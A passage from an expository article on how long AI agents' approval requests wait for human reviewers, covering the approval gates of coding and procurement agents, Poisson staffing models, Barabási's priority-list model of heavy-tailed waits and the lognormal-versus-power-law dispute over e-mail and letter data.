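# How long AI agents wait for human approval: bursts, heavy tails and the limits of Poisson staffing models

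## Approval requests as a queue

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, with tools such as a command line, a code repository or a purchasing system. Many organisations let an agent take certain steps only after a person approves them, a checkpoint called an approval gate. An approval request is a proposed agent action, or a finished piece of agent work, that waits at the gate until a person decides on it. One person often supervises several agents, so requests may arrive while the reviewer is busy with an earlier one or away from the screen, and they then form a queue.

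Queueing theory uses probability to calculate how long people or tasks wait in a queue. The formulas managers use for staffing mostly assume that arrivals come at random at a steady average rate. A separate line of research began in 2005, when the physicist Albert-László Barabási tried to explain why people answer most of their letters and e-mails quickly and a few after a very long time. He proposed that people usually do the most important task on a list first and leave the others waiting.

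### Three kinds of gate

For most users, the first approval requests they meet are a coding agent's permission prompts. In Manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) that with prompts this frequent a user could not start a large task and walk away. It introduced a mode in which a second model, a classifier, checks actions in the user's place. That mode became the default for most subscribers in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so the same person can give two kinds of request very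 different amounts of thought.

An organisation that runs many agents may instead send doubtful actions to a shared group of operators. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which presents a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, uses a purchasing agent as an example. The software suspends any purchase order of €50,000 or more and sends it to a group of procurement managers, who can approve, deny or change it. If they don't decide within 600 seconds, the order counts as denied. A changed order goes through the automatic checks again. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a similar review centre as a single queue served by several human experts, with no limit on how many requests can wait.

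The third gate is pull request review, at the end of the work. A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code, which the project's maintainers review before they merge it. Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting service GitHub, opens its pull requests as drafts, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an approval from the person who requested the work does not count toward the number a repository requires, so someone else has to approve it. The pull request may also wait earlier, because by default the automated tests do not run until a person clicks a button. GitHub acknowledged in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that this slows the work, and it let administrators turn the requirement off. Since September 2026, administrators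 can also let Copilot's own review count as a required approval, though this option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

In the public repositories that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, maintainers at first merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests by humans.

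Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists the typical wait as minutes when a tool needs an answer from a user, and as months or years for approvals inside a long-running workflow.

### The life of one request

Suppose a purchasing agent at Besanson's desk proposes a €62,000 order at 10:00. A manager notices the alert at 10:03, finishes something else, opens the request at 10:07 and approves it at 10:09. The agent resumes a few seconds later. The waiting time, from the request until a reviewer starts on it, is seven minutes. The review time is the next two minutes. Their sum is the oversight delay, the time from request to decision. Here it is nine minutes, just inside the 600-second window. If the manager had opened the request at 10:08:30 and taken the same two minutes to review it, the order would have lapsed before the decision.

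The wait has two parts with different causes. For the first three minutes nobody knew about the request, and for the next four somebody knew but was doing other work. A louder alert can shorten only the first part. Barabási's explanation applies to the second, because people can rank only the tasks they know about.

Software tends to record fewer moments in an approval request than an analyst would like. Cloudflare's sample code stores one timestamp when the request appears and another when the reviewer decides. Anthropic's Claude Code can export a trace of each tool call that separates the time spent waiting for a permission decision from the time spent executing the action. Neither records when the reviewer noticed or opened the request. The oversight delay is therefore a single number, and a reviewer who was away for eight minutes and read for one looks the same as a reviewer who read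 for nine.

The last step, from decision to resumption, is normally short and isn't part of the oversight delay, which ends at the decision. In Apache Airflow, an open-source scheduler for data-processing tasks, an agent's task now occupies no computing slot while it waits. After the reviewer answers, the scheduler restarts the task in a new process, as Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes. Older versions kept the task running and checked for an answer every ten seconds by default.

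Some requests never get a decision. Besanson's desk then denies the action, and an Airflow task fails once its time limit passes. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after four hours, escalate to a manager after 24 and stop waiting after seven days.

### An example desk

In a hypothetical example, one reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive. Agents make 24 requests an hour on average, and a review takes two minutes on average.

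The first assumption about this desk is Poisson arrivals: requests come independently of one another at a steady average rate, λ. Adan and Resing (2015), in *Queueing Systems*, a textbook, give the chance of exactly k arrivals in a period of length t as

P(k arrivals) = (λt)^k · e^(−λt) / k!

Random arrivals are far from evenly spaced. The example desk receives an average of four requests every ten minutes, but eight or more arrive in about 5% of ten-minute periods and none arrive in about 2%. The Poisson assumption is convenient when many agents share a desk, because independent Poisson streams combine into another Poisson stream.

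The gaps between Poisson arrivals follow an exponential distribution, and the example desk assumes the same of its review times. For an exponential time with mean m, the chance of lasting longer than t is

P(X > t) = e^(−t/m)

If review times are exponential with a mean of two minutes, about 5% of reviews take longer than six. Exponential times are also memoryless, so a review that has already lasted five minutes will take another two on average, the same as one that has just begun. This is implausible for a person reading a document, but it makes the calculations easy.

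To compare variability across quantities of different size, queueing theorists use the squared coefficient of variation,

c² = variance / mean²

The squared coefficient of variation, c², is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 for times that never vary, 1 for exponential times, and above 1 for times that vary more than exponential ones. Virtamo shows in *Queueing Theory* that, with Poisson arrivals and a single server, the mean wait grows in proportion to 1 + c², where c² is that of the service time.

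Utilisation is the share of reviewing capacity that the incoming work uses up. For one reviewer it is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean review time:

ρ = λ × mean review time = 24 per hour × 2 minutes = 48 minutes per hour = 0.8

The reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a utilisation of 0.8. The queue grows without limit if utilisation is above 1, and also at exactly 1 unless the times between arrivals and the review times are both constant.

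Little's law connects numbers with times. The average number of requests in a system, L, equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time T that each one spends there:

L = λ × T

Little's law holds for distributions of any shape, as long as reviewers keep up with requests. It also applies to the waiting line alone, where the average backlog divided by the arrival rate gives the average wait. This is useful for checking logs.

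### How long requests wait at the example desk

These pieces are enough to find the mean wait, W. Because Poisson arrivals come at random moments, a new request finds on average the same number of requests at the desk as an outside observer would, namely L. Each of them needs two more minutes on average, including the one already under review, since exponential times have no memory. So W = 2L. By Little's law L = 0.4 × (W + 2), where 0.4 is the arrival rate per minute and W + 2 the mean oversight delay. Hence

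W = 2 × 0.4 × (W + 2) = 0.8W + 1.6, which gives W = 8 minutes.

The mean oversight delay is then ten minutes. At any moment there are on average 3.2 requests waiting and 0.8 under review.

The long waits need the whole distribution. In Virtamo's derivation, the total time in such a system is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the service rate minus the arrival rate. Here that is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per minute, which again gives a mean of ten minutes. One request in five finds the reviewer free and does not wait. The other four-fifths have waits that are exponential with the same ten-minute mean, so that

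P(wait > t) = 0.8 · e^(−t/10)

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95th percentile, t = 10 × ln(0.8/0.05) = 10 × ln 16, or about 28 minutes. Setting it equal to 0.01 gives the 99th percentile, 10 × ln 80, or about 44 minutes. The median is under five minutes. In an eight-hour day of 192 requests, about ten wait longer than 28 minutes, and about two of those wait longer than 44.

Even in this simple queue, the mean wait can hide how many requests miss their deadline. Besanson models the escalation desk with the same two assumptions and calls escalation ineffective if the expected wait exceeds the time available. With a ten-minute window, the example desk passes this test because its mean wait is eight minutes. But the chance that a request has no decision after ten minutes is e^(−1), or 37%. The share would be somewhat lower if the desk dropped lapsed requests, because that would free time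 for the rest.

Later sections change one assumption about the desk at a time and compare the results with the baseline of 8, 28 and 44 minutes.

### Exponential, lognormal and power-law tails

An exponential tail thins out quickly. At the example desk, the share of requests still waiting falls by 90% every 23 minutes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of very long values falls more slowly than any exponential. Two heavy-tailed distributions, the lognormal and the power law, come up repeatedly in research on human delays. A time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. It follows a power law if, above some minimum, its probability density is proportional to t^(−α) for some α. Under a power law, multiplying a time above that minimum by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number.

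The table compares three distributions with the same mean of ten minutes. The lognormal has a squared coefficient of variation of 4, and the power law has α = 2.5, which makes its variance infinite.

| Chance that the time exceeds | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5.0% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 100 minutes | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 minutes | practically zero | 0.001% | 0.02% |

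The exponential, lognormal and power-law distributions give similar probabilities of a wait longer than half an hour, so a desk that looked only at ordinary waits could hardly tell which one it had. At 100 minutes, the exponential gives almost no chance of a longer wait, while the two heavy-tailed distributions still agree. Those two differ clearly only for waits so rare that, even under the power law, an analyst needs more than 5,000 observations to expect one beyond 1,000 minutes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, tested 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws and found it extremely difficult to tell lognormal from power-law behaviour.

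Real waiting times cannot follow a power law forever. *Power-law Distributions in Information Science* (2010) describes a common modification, the power law with an exponential cutoff, which looks like a power law at small values and drops exponentially at large ones. It multiplies the power law by e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the cutoff. If τ is 200 minutes, this factor lowers the density by about 10% at 20 minutes and by a factor of about 150 at 1,000 minutes. Strictly speaking, the resulting distribution is no longer heavy-tailed, and its variance is finite. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found that the version with a cutoff fitted almost a dozen of their data sets, including telephone calls and e-mail address books, clearly better than the pure power law. A timeout at an approval gate cuts off the tail more abruptly, because it ends every remaining wait after the same length of time.

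### Inter-event time and waiting time

Heavy tails can appear in both inter-event times and waiting times, and much of the argument about human delays depends on distinguishing the two. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, define the inter-event time as the interval between two consecutive events in a sequence, such as two e-mails that one person sends. A task's waiting time is the interval from its arrival to its execution. An event sequence is bursty when many events occur close together, followed by long gaps, which makes its inter-event times heavy-tailed.

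Waiting times can vary widely when inter-event times do not, and vice versa. If a reviewer decides one request every two and a half minutes and always takes the newest, the inter-event times are regular, but an old request may wait all day. If an agent makes thirty requests in a minute and none for the next hour, the inter-event times are irregular, but no request waits if thirty reviewers are ready.

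The literature has sometimes conflated inter-event times with waiting times. Early work sorted human activities into two classes by the exponent of their inter-event times, but Karsai and Jo point out that the classes technically rest on waiting-time exponents. Barabási linked the two by arguing that both exponents could have the same value. So bursts in an agent's log of requests do not by themselves show that any request waited long, and they give no information about how the reviewer chose what to do next.

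Two questions remain about approval requests. The first is whether Barabási's priority-list model, in which people do the most important task first, describes how these requests wait for a reviewer. The second is when a Poisson staffing model, which sets the number of reviewers by assuming Poisson arrivals and exponential review times, underestimates the delay.

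## How a priority list produces long waits

In Barabási's priority-list model, the order in which a person takes up tasks is enough to make some of them wait a very long time. Every task takes the same time, the person is always available, and work does not arrive in bursts. The list has a fixed length in Barabási's version but can grow in an older one from queueing theory, and the two versions produce waiting-time distributions with different tails.

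### A list of fixed length

Barabási's *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005) describes a person who keeps a list of L tasks. Time runs in steps, each long enough to do one task.

1. Each task gets a priority when it joins the list, for example a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps it until it leaves.
2. In each step, with probability p, the person does the task with the highest priority.
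3. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, the person picks a task at random and does that one.
4. The finished task leaves the list. A new task with a new random priority takes its place, so the list always holds L tasks.

Barabási added the random choice because people sometimes do a minor task before more important ones, for instance when the minor task has a deadline. The range of the priorities doesn't matter, because only their ranking affects what the person does next.

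Suppose the list holds two tasks, with priorities 0.7 and 0.4, and p is close to 1. The person does the 0.7 task first. If the next task to arrive has priority 0.55, the person does it before the 0.4 task. If the one after that has priority 0.2, the person does the 0.4 task, and the 0.2 task stays on the list. A new task now has an 80% chance of outranking it. When a task with a priority below 0.2 arrives, the person does the 0.2 task, and the new one gets stuck and is even easier to outrank. After a while, the person does almost every new task immediately and rarely does the other task on the list.

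Barabási simulated a list of 100 tasks for a million steps. With p = 0.99999, the time tasks spent on the list followed a power law with exponent 1. With p = 0.00001, which is almost pure random choice, the distribution was exponential. The length of the list did not change the exponent, and a list of two tasks was enough to produce it.

Barabási fixed the length of the list to represent human memory, which can hold only a few tasks at a time. Agents at an approval gate can produce a list of fixed length for a different reason. Suppose two agents share a reviewer, and each waits for a decision on its request, then immediately makes another. The list then always holds two requests. This is an extreme case of a closed loop, in which an agent makes no further requests while it waits for a decision. If one agent's request has a low priority, it stays on the list while the other agent gets one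 decision after another.

### The exact distribution for two tasks

The physicist Alexei Vázquez solved the model for a list of two. The derivation in Vázquez's *Exact results for the Barabási model of human dynamics* follows a single task with priority x, where priorities are uniform between 0 and 1. In its first step the task competes with the one already on the list. If it loses, it becomes the old task, and in every later step it competes with a newcomer. The chance that the newcomer wins is

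q(x) = p(1 − x) + (1 − p)/2

The first term covers the steps in which the person chooses by priority and the new task has the higher priority. The second covers the steps in which the person chooses at random. With p = 0.99, an old task with priority 0.5 stays for another 2 steps on average, one with priority 0.1 for about 10, and one with priority 0.01 for about 67. A task with priority 0 can leave only when the person picks it at random, so it stays for 200 steps on average.

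For any given priority, the remaining time on the list has an exponential type of distribution, because the chance of leaving is the same in every step. The power law comes from mixing tasks whose rates of leaving differ enormously. A task with a low priority is more likely to lose its first step and less likely to win any later one. In Vázquez's equations these two effects balance exactly: the chance of losing the first step, multiplied by the chance of winning a given later one, is (1 − p²)/4 whatever the priority. Averaging over all priorities then gives the chance that a task spends τ steps on the list:

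P(1) = 1 − [(1 − p²)/4p] · ln[(1 + p)/(1 − p)]

P(τ) = [(1 − p²)/4p] · [((1 + p)/2)^(τ−1) − ((1 − p)/2)^(τ−1)] / (τ − 1), for τ > 1

Here τ includes the step in which the person does the task, so τ = 1 means no wait at all. The division by τ − 1 is the power law with exponent 1. The term ((1 + p)/2)^(τ−1) supplies an exponential cutoff at

τ₀ = 1 / ln[2/(1 + p)]

The table gives the results for four values of p.

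| p | Done in the first step | Mean steps, all tasks | Mean steps, the rest | More than 100 steps | Cutoff τ₀ in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 3 | practically never | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 84.5% | 2 | 7.4 | 0.005% | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 2 | 39 | 0.28% | 199.5 |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 2 | 264 | 0.12% | 1,999.5 |

If each step is a two-minute review, the cutoff is about 39 minutes at p = 0.9 and more than six and a half hours at p = 0.99. So a reviewer who departs from the priority order once in a hundred decisions handles 97% of requests straight away but leaves a few on the list for most of a working day.

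Stays of more than 100 steps are rarer at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.99 because fewer tasks get stuck, although those that do stay much longer. Vázquez pointed out that as p approaches 1, the power law becomes cleaner but applies to a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero. The e-mail data are needed to check whether real correspondence contains such a large share of immediate replies.

For longer lists, Anteneodo (2009), in *Exact results for the Barabási queuing model*, derived a cutoff of roughly L/(1 − p) steps, where L is the number of tasks on the list. A task at the bottom of the list has to wait for a step in which the choice is random, which happens in a fraction 1 − p of steps, and then has a one in L chance of being chosen. With seven tasks and p = 0.99, the cutoff is about 700 steps. In Barabási's simulation, with 100 tasks and p = 0.99999, it would have been about ten million steps,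 ten times the length of the run, so the simulation could not have shown the cutoff.

Anteneodo also found that the exponent is 1 only when p is close to 1. In simulations of long lists with an intermediate p, such as 0.6, the exponent was 3/2.

### Why the mean stays the same

The mean time on the list is two steps in every row of the table. The list always holds L tasks and one new task arrives per step, so Little's law gives L = 1 × T, where T is the mean time on the list in steps.

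This argument holds however the person chooses tasks. The priority rule can only shift waiting from one task to another, so when most tasks are done immediately, the few that remain wait correspondingly longer. The variance of the waiting time shows how unevenly the rule spreads the waiting. For a list of two, Vázquez's distribution implies a variance of 2(1 + p²)/(1 − p²), which is 2 under random choice (p = 0), 19 at p = 0.9 and 199 at p = 0.99.

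Vázquez reached the same result by counting. After t steps, the tasks have spent a total of Lt steps on the list. Part of this total belongs to finished tasks, and the rest to the L − 1 tasks still on the list. The finished tasks therefore cannot average more than L steps each. If every task eventually gets its turn, the unfinished tasks' share of the total becomes negligible as t grows, and the finished tasks average L steps each.

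This bound also rules out a pure power law with an exponent of 2 or less, because its mean is infinite. So if a list of fixed length produces an exponent of 1, the tail must have a cutoff, whatever rule the person follows.

The case p = 1, with no random choices, is an exception. The lowest priority on the list can only fall, and the model never settles into a steady state. In the long run the person does each new task in one step, and the other L − 1 tasks stay forever. The mean wait for finished tasks then drops from L to 1, so even a little random choice changes the long-run behaviour. For a list of two, *Critical transient in the Barabási model of human dynamics* derived the exact distribution at p = 1 and found a power law with a different exponent. *Priority queues with bursty arrivals of incoming tasks* (Masuda, Kim and Kahng, 2008) gives that exponent as 2.

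### A list that can grow

At most approval desks, requests arrive whether or not the reviewer has finished the last one, so the list varies in length. Alan Cobham introduced a model for this case in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), half a century before Barabási's model. His example was a crowded communication channel where urgent messages go ahead of routine ones. He assumed random arrivals and derived the mean wait at each level of priority. Walraevens, Demoor and colleagues noted in *Stochastic queueing-theory approach to human dynamics* (2012) that priority models were well developed in queueing theory before physicists took them up.

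Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, used a version with continuous priorities. Tasks arrive as a Poisson process at rate λ. The person always takes the one with the highest priority, finishes tasks at rate μ, and can have any number of them on the list. Utilisation is ρ = λ/μ. For long times, the distribution has the form

P(τ) ∝ τ^(−3/2) · e^(−τ/τ₀), with τ₀ = 1 / [μ(1 − √ρ)²]

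The exponent 3/2 comes from how long the least important request on the list waits. The reviewer starts on it only when all the others are gone. The number of requests ahead of it goes up by one with each arrival and down by one with each finished review. If arrivals and reviews are equally frequent, this number follows a random walk, like the running score in a game of coin tosses. The time a random walk takes to return to its starting point has a density proportional to t^(−3/2), because the walk occasionally goes very far before it returns.

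When the reviewer works faster than requests arrive, the walk drifts towards zero and very long excursions become exponentially rare. *Biased Diffusion and Universality in Model Queues* (Grinstein and Linsker, 2006) derives the tail by treating the number of requests ahead as a diffusing particle with such a drift. It confirms the exponent of 3/2 for times well below τ₀ and finds a slightly faster decay, τ^(−5/2) · e^(−τ/τ₀), for times well above it.

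At ρ = 1 exactly, the cutoff disappears and the power law continues without limit. Above 1, the list grows steadily, and the person never gets to a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of the tasks. Suppose the example desk received 36 requests an hour while its reviewer could handle 30. Utilisation would be 1.2 and the backlog would grow by six requests an hour. The sixth of requests with the lowest priorities would never get a decision, and the waits of the rest would have a power-law tail with exponent 3/2. Under first come, first served, every request would get its turn whatever its priority, but waits would grow through the day. Cobham's formula for the mean wait does not cover overload, as Cobham conceded in a one-page correction, *Priority Assignment* (1955).

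A pure power law therefore requires a desk that is exactly at capacity or overloaded. Barabási considered this a weakness of the growing list as a model of people, because nothing in it makes tasks arrive at the same rate as they are finished. A list of fixed length avoids this problem because each finished task makes room for exactly one new one. Vázquez and colleagues considered overload the most realistic case for humans, who often take on tasks that they never do. *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010) instead treats the balance between work and available time as something people keep adjusting, at a cost, as their tasks pile up or run out.

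### The example desk with priorities

Suppose the reviewer at the example desk now takes the most important request first instead of the oldest, and never interrupts a review. Priorities are random and unrelated to how long a review takes.

The mean wait remains 8 minutes. *Queue with priorities*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, calls a rule work-conserving if the reviewer is never idle while a request waits and the rule changes neither the arrivals nor the length of the reviews. Under such a rule the reviewer is busy at the same times as before. If priority is also unrelated to the length of a review, the average backlog is still 3.2 requests, and Little's law gives 3.2/0.4 = 8 minutes. A reviewer who favoured short reviews could lower the mean, because more requests would leave early.

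The wait of an individual request depends heavily on its priority. With priorities x spread evenly from 0 to 1, Cobham's formula becomes

W(x) = 1.6 / (0.2 + 0.8x)² minutes

The 1.6 is the average time until the reviewer finishes the current review, counted as zero when the reviewer is free. The bracket is the share of the reviewer's time left after handling more important requests. A request with the highest priority waits 1.6 minutes on average, one in the middle 4.4 minutes and one at the bottom 40 minutes. The average of W(x) over all priorities is again 8 minutes.

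The tail changes much more. At this desk μ is 0.5 per minute and √ρ is 0.894, so

τ₀ = 1 / [0.5 × (1 − 0.894)²] ≈ 179 minutes

The tail's decay time has grown from 10 minutes to about three hours. Solving the model numerically gives the rest of the distribution.

| Waiting time at the example desk | Oldest first | Highest priority first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median | 4.7 minutes | just under 2 minutes |
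| 95th percentile | 28 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 44 minutes | about 100 minutes |
| Chance of more than three hours | about 1 in 80 million | about 3 in 1,000 |

More than half of all requests wait less under the priority rule, and the 95th-percentile wait rises by only a quarter. The large increases fall on the slowest one or two requests in a hundred, so a manager who looked at typical waits would probably call the change an improvement.

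The priority rule lengthens the time scale of the tail by a factor of (1 + √ρ)/(1 − √ρ), which grows as the desk gets busier. With two-minute reviews, the time scale rises from 4 minutes to 23 at a utilisation (ρ) of 0.5. At 0.9, it rises from 20 minutes to nearly 13 hours, longer than most reviewers' working day.

Long waits can therefore arise even when arrivals are Poisson. The desks in the left and right columns have the same arrivals and the same exponential review times, and differ only in the order of review. So very long waits in a log are no evidence that requests came in bursts. Confirming that arrivals are Poisson is also not enough to justify the usual waiting-time formula, because its percentiles also depend on the reviewer taking requests in order of arrival. For the right-hand desk, the formula would give the correct mean but a 99th percentile less than half the true value.

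Below full utilisation, the distribution of waits always ends in an exponential cutoff, so it is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. At a utilisation of 0.8, the power law is hardly visible even before the cutoff. Under a pure power law with exponent 3/2, the chance of waiting longer than a given time falls by a factor of about 3 when that time is multiplied by ten. At the example desk, it falls by a factor of about 5 between 2 and 20 minutes, and by a factor of more than 30 between 18 minutes and three hours. Vázquez and colleagues demonstrated the power law in simulations with utilisations of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which leave a desk little slack.

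### What else can change the exponent

The exponent is not a reliable test of whether a list has a fixed length or can grow. In the two models, a short list of fixed length gives an exponent of 1 and a list that can grow gives 3/2, but small changes to the models can break this pattern. Grinstein and Linsker kept the length of the list fixed but divided the tasks into two classes, such as e-mails and household chores. The person switches to the other class only if its top task is more important by a set margin, which represents the effort of switching. With a margin of 0.2, the exponent was close to 3/2 instead of 1. Although the total stays fixed, tasks of the neglected class can accumulate, so each class behaves like a list that can grow.

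Changing the selection rule can also change the exponent. In a variant that Vázquez and colleagues describe, the chance of choosing a task is proportional to its priority raised to a power s, and the exponent of the waiting times is 1 + 1/s. With s = 2, the exponent is again 3/2. They had no evidence that people choose tasks this way.

Tasks that need two people shift the exponent too. In *Waiting time dynamics of priority-queue networks*, Min, Goh and Kim (2009) simulated groups in which each person has a priority list and some tasks involve a pair. If one person can start a joint task and the other must join in, as with a phone call, the exponents range from about 1 to about 3, depending on the group's size and who is linked to whom. If both must rank the task first at the same moment, a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else gradually stops doing joint tasks, because one person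 waits for a second, who is waiting for a third. An approval that needs two reviewers in the same meeting resembles this case, but letting them sign separately avoids the conflict.

### When the arrivals are bursty as well

All these models assume that tasks arrive steadily, one at a time. Masuda and colleagues compared this assumption with records of phone calls and e-mails. The number of calls that reached a mobile-phone station in ten seconds fitted a Poisson distribution well. But the number of e-mails that reached one user's mailbox in periods of 500 to 1,000 seconds followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, and for other users the exponent was as high as 3.

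They then gave the growing list bursty arrivals. In each time step, a batch of tasks arrives with probability λ, and the chance that it contains n tasks is proportional to n^(−γ). The person does the most important task on the list with probability μ. Below full utilisation, waiting times follow a power law with exponent γ − 1 and no exponential cutoff, so in this model waits are heavy-tailed in the strict sense even when the person has plenty of spare capacity.

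If a batch of n tasks reaches a person who has no other tasks and does one per step, one task waits no steps, one waits one step, and so on up to n − 1. Every batch larger than τ therefore contributes exactly one wait of τ steps. The frequency of such batches falls as τ^(−(γ−1)), so the frequency of waits of τ steps does too. This holds whatever order the person does the tasks in. With bursts of this kind, first come, first served would produce the same exponent, so a power law in the waits would not be evidence of a priority list.

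The mean wait can also be infinite, even when the person has spare capacity. Masuda and colleagues simulated a case in which γ is 2.5 and an average of 0.58 tasks arrive per step, while the person can do one, so utilisation is 58%. Their formula gives an infinite mean list length whenever γ is 3 or less, and by Little's law the mean wait is then infinite too. At or above full utilisation, the exponent is 3/2 if γ is greater than 3, as with steady arrivals, and (2γ − 3)/(γ − 1) if γ is between 2 and 3.

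The theory requires γ to be greater than 2, because otherwise the average batch size is infinite. It therefore does not cover the mailbox that Masuda and colleagues used to motivate it, which has an exponent of 1.5. Real batches also have a maximum size. If fifty agents share a desk and each can have only one open request, the power law for batch sizes cannot extend past fifty.

Less extreme clustering also affects the lowest-priority requests. *Tail probabilities of low-priority waiting times* (2000) examined a queue with two priority classes in which arrivals depend on a randomly changing background state, so busy and quiet periods can alternate. The tail of the waiting time for the low-priority class was often not a simple exponential.

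## What correspondence data show, and the rival explanation

The evidence for the priority-list model comes from records of everyday activity, much of it correspondence. Barabási first studied e-mail at one university. In *Human Dynamics*, Oliveira and Barabási (2005) studied the letters of Darwin and Einstein. Vázquez and colleagues added Freud's letters, web visits, library loans and a stockbroker's trades.

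| Activity | Sample | Time measured | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 3,188 university accounts, 129,135 messages, about three months | Gaps between messages a user sent | about 1 |
| E-mail replies | one user from the same records | Time to reply | 1.0 |
| Web visits | about 250,000 visitors to a Hungarian news portal, one month | Gaps between a visitor's page downloads | about 1 |
| Library loans | 2,247 borrowers at the University of Notre Dame, 48,409 loans, three years | Gaps between a borrower's loans | about 1 |
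| Stock trades | one broker, 54,374 trades, four years | Gaps between trades, leaving out the nights | 1.3, with a cutoff at 76 minutes |
| Darwin's letters | 7,591 sent, 6,530 received | Time to reply, in days | 1.45 ± 0.1 |
| Einstein's letters | 14,512 sent, 16,289 received | Time to reply, in days | 1.47 ± 0.1 |
| Freud's letters | 3,183 sent, 2,675 received | Time to reply, in days | about 1.5 |

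Only the e-mails and letters show how long anything waited. A library's records give the date of a loan but not when the borrower decided to get the book. Even for correspondence, the researchers had to guess which messages were replies. They counted the next message to the same person as the reply, so an unrelated e-mail three days later would count as a three-day wait. Some of the longest delays in the letters are old acquaintances getting back in touch, but others are genuinely late replies. In October 1921 Einstein answered a letter from September 1920, which he had found while "eating myself through a mountain of correspondence". Still, 63% of Darwin's replies and 53% of Einstein's took less than ten days.

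The exponents match the two versions of the model. E-mail is near 1, the value for a list of fixed length, and letters are near 3/2, the value for a list that can grow. Darwin answered 32% of the letters he received and Einstein 24%, so Oliveira and Barabási treated both men as overloaded, the case in which the growing list produces a power law without a cutoff. The letter counts fit this picture less well, because at a response rate of 32%, only about 2,100 of the 7,591 letters Darwin wrote were replies. Some of the rest may answer letters that have not survived, but he evidently had time to write thousands that were not replies.

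Barabási also considered whether long messages take longer to answer. For the user he studied, message size did not correlate with reply time, which suggests that reading time was not the main cause of the delays.

### From waiting times to gaps

Half of the exponents in the table describe gaps between actions, while the model predicts how long tasks wait. In the model, the person finishes one task at every step, so the gaps between actions are all equal, however long some tasks stay on the list. Vázquez and colleagues proposed two ways to relate waiting times to gaps between actions.

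In one of them, the list holds kinds of activity instead of single tasks. "Do e-mail" competes with "go shopping", and when the person finishes with e-mail, the entry goes back on the list with a new priority. The gap between two e-mail sessions is then exactly the time the entry waited. This could explain the long gaps between sessions, but it explains little about the short gaps between messages within a session.

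The other involves two people who answer each other. The gap between one person's successive messages is the sum of both people's waiting times, and if these follow power laws with the same exponent, so does the sum. This works for a single exchange, but a user with many correspondents sends other messages in between, which breaks up the long gaps.

Barabási's direct evidence was the e-mail user whose gaps and reply times both had an exponent of about 1. He concluded that the waiting times drive the gaps. The exponents could also match because the gaps drive the waiting times, since someone who answers mail only in occasional sessions will reply late to messages that arrive between sessions. Messages also reached this user in bursts, with gaps between arrivals that followed a power law with exponent 0.98, whereas the model assumes a steady supply of tasks.

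### The lognormal dispute

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, examined the same e-mail records and argued that a lognormal distribution fits them better. The lognormal density at time t is proportional to

(1/t) · e^(−(ln t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln t. A power law with exponent 1 is the first factor alone. If σ is large, the second factor changes so slowly that the two are hard to tell apart. With σ = 2, for example, it falls to about a half at ten times the median and to 7% at a hundred times. The difference is easier to see in the logarithms of the times, which are spread evenly under the power law and form a bell curve under the lognormal. For a user who sent about eight e-mails a day, the three critics found a bell curve with its peak at about 45 minutes.

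Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral analysed the data at greater length in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* (2006). They dropped accounts with fewer than 11 sent messages and accounts that looked like bulk mailers, and merged messages of identical size sent within five seconds of each other. This left 1,152 users. For the 1,016 with enough data, they compared a lognormal with a power law of exponent 1, which they tested only between 100 and 10,000 seconds, the range Barabási had claimed for it. They started with a 95% probability that the power law was right. As they updated it user by user, it fell to practically zero. Reply times gave the same result. A mixture of two lognormals fitted the reply times better still, with peaks at about an hour and about two days.

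These near-certain probabilities overstate the evidence. The calculation wrongly uses the p-value of a goodness-of-fit test as the probability of the data under each model. It also tests a power law that stops abruptly at both ends of the range, rather than the distribution with an exponential cutoff that Vázquez had derived from the model.

In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vázquez (2005) conceded that a lognormal may fit some users as well as a power law does. They noted that both distributions contain the factor 1/t and that the records were too short to tell them apart. They attributed the implausibly short gaps to the mail server splitting long recipient lists into batches, and considered those gaps irrelevant to the tail. Their main objection was that the critics had no mechanism: "Where would a lognormal distribution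 come from?"

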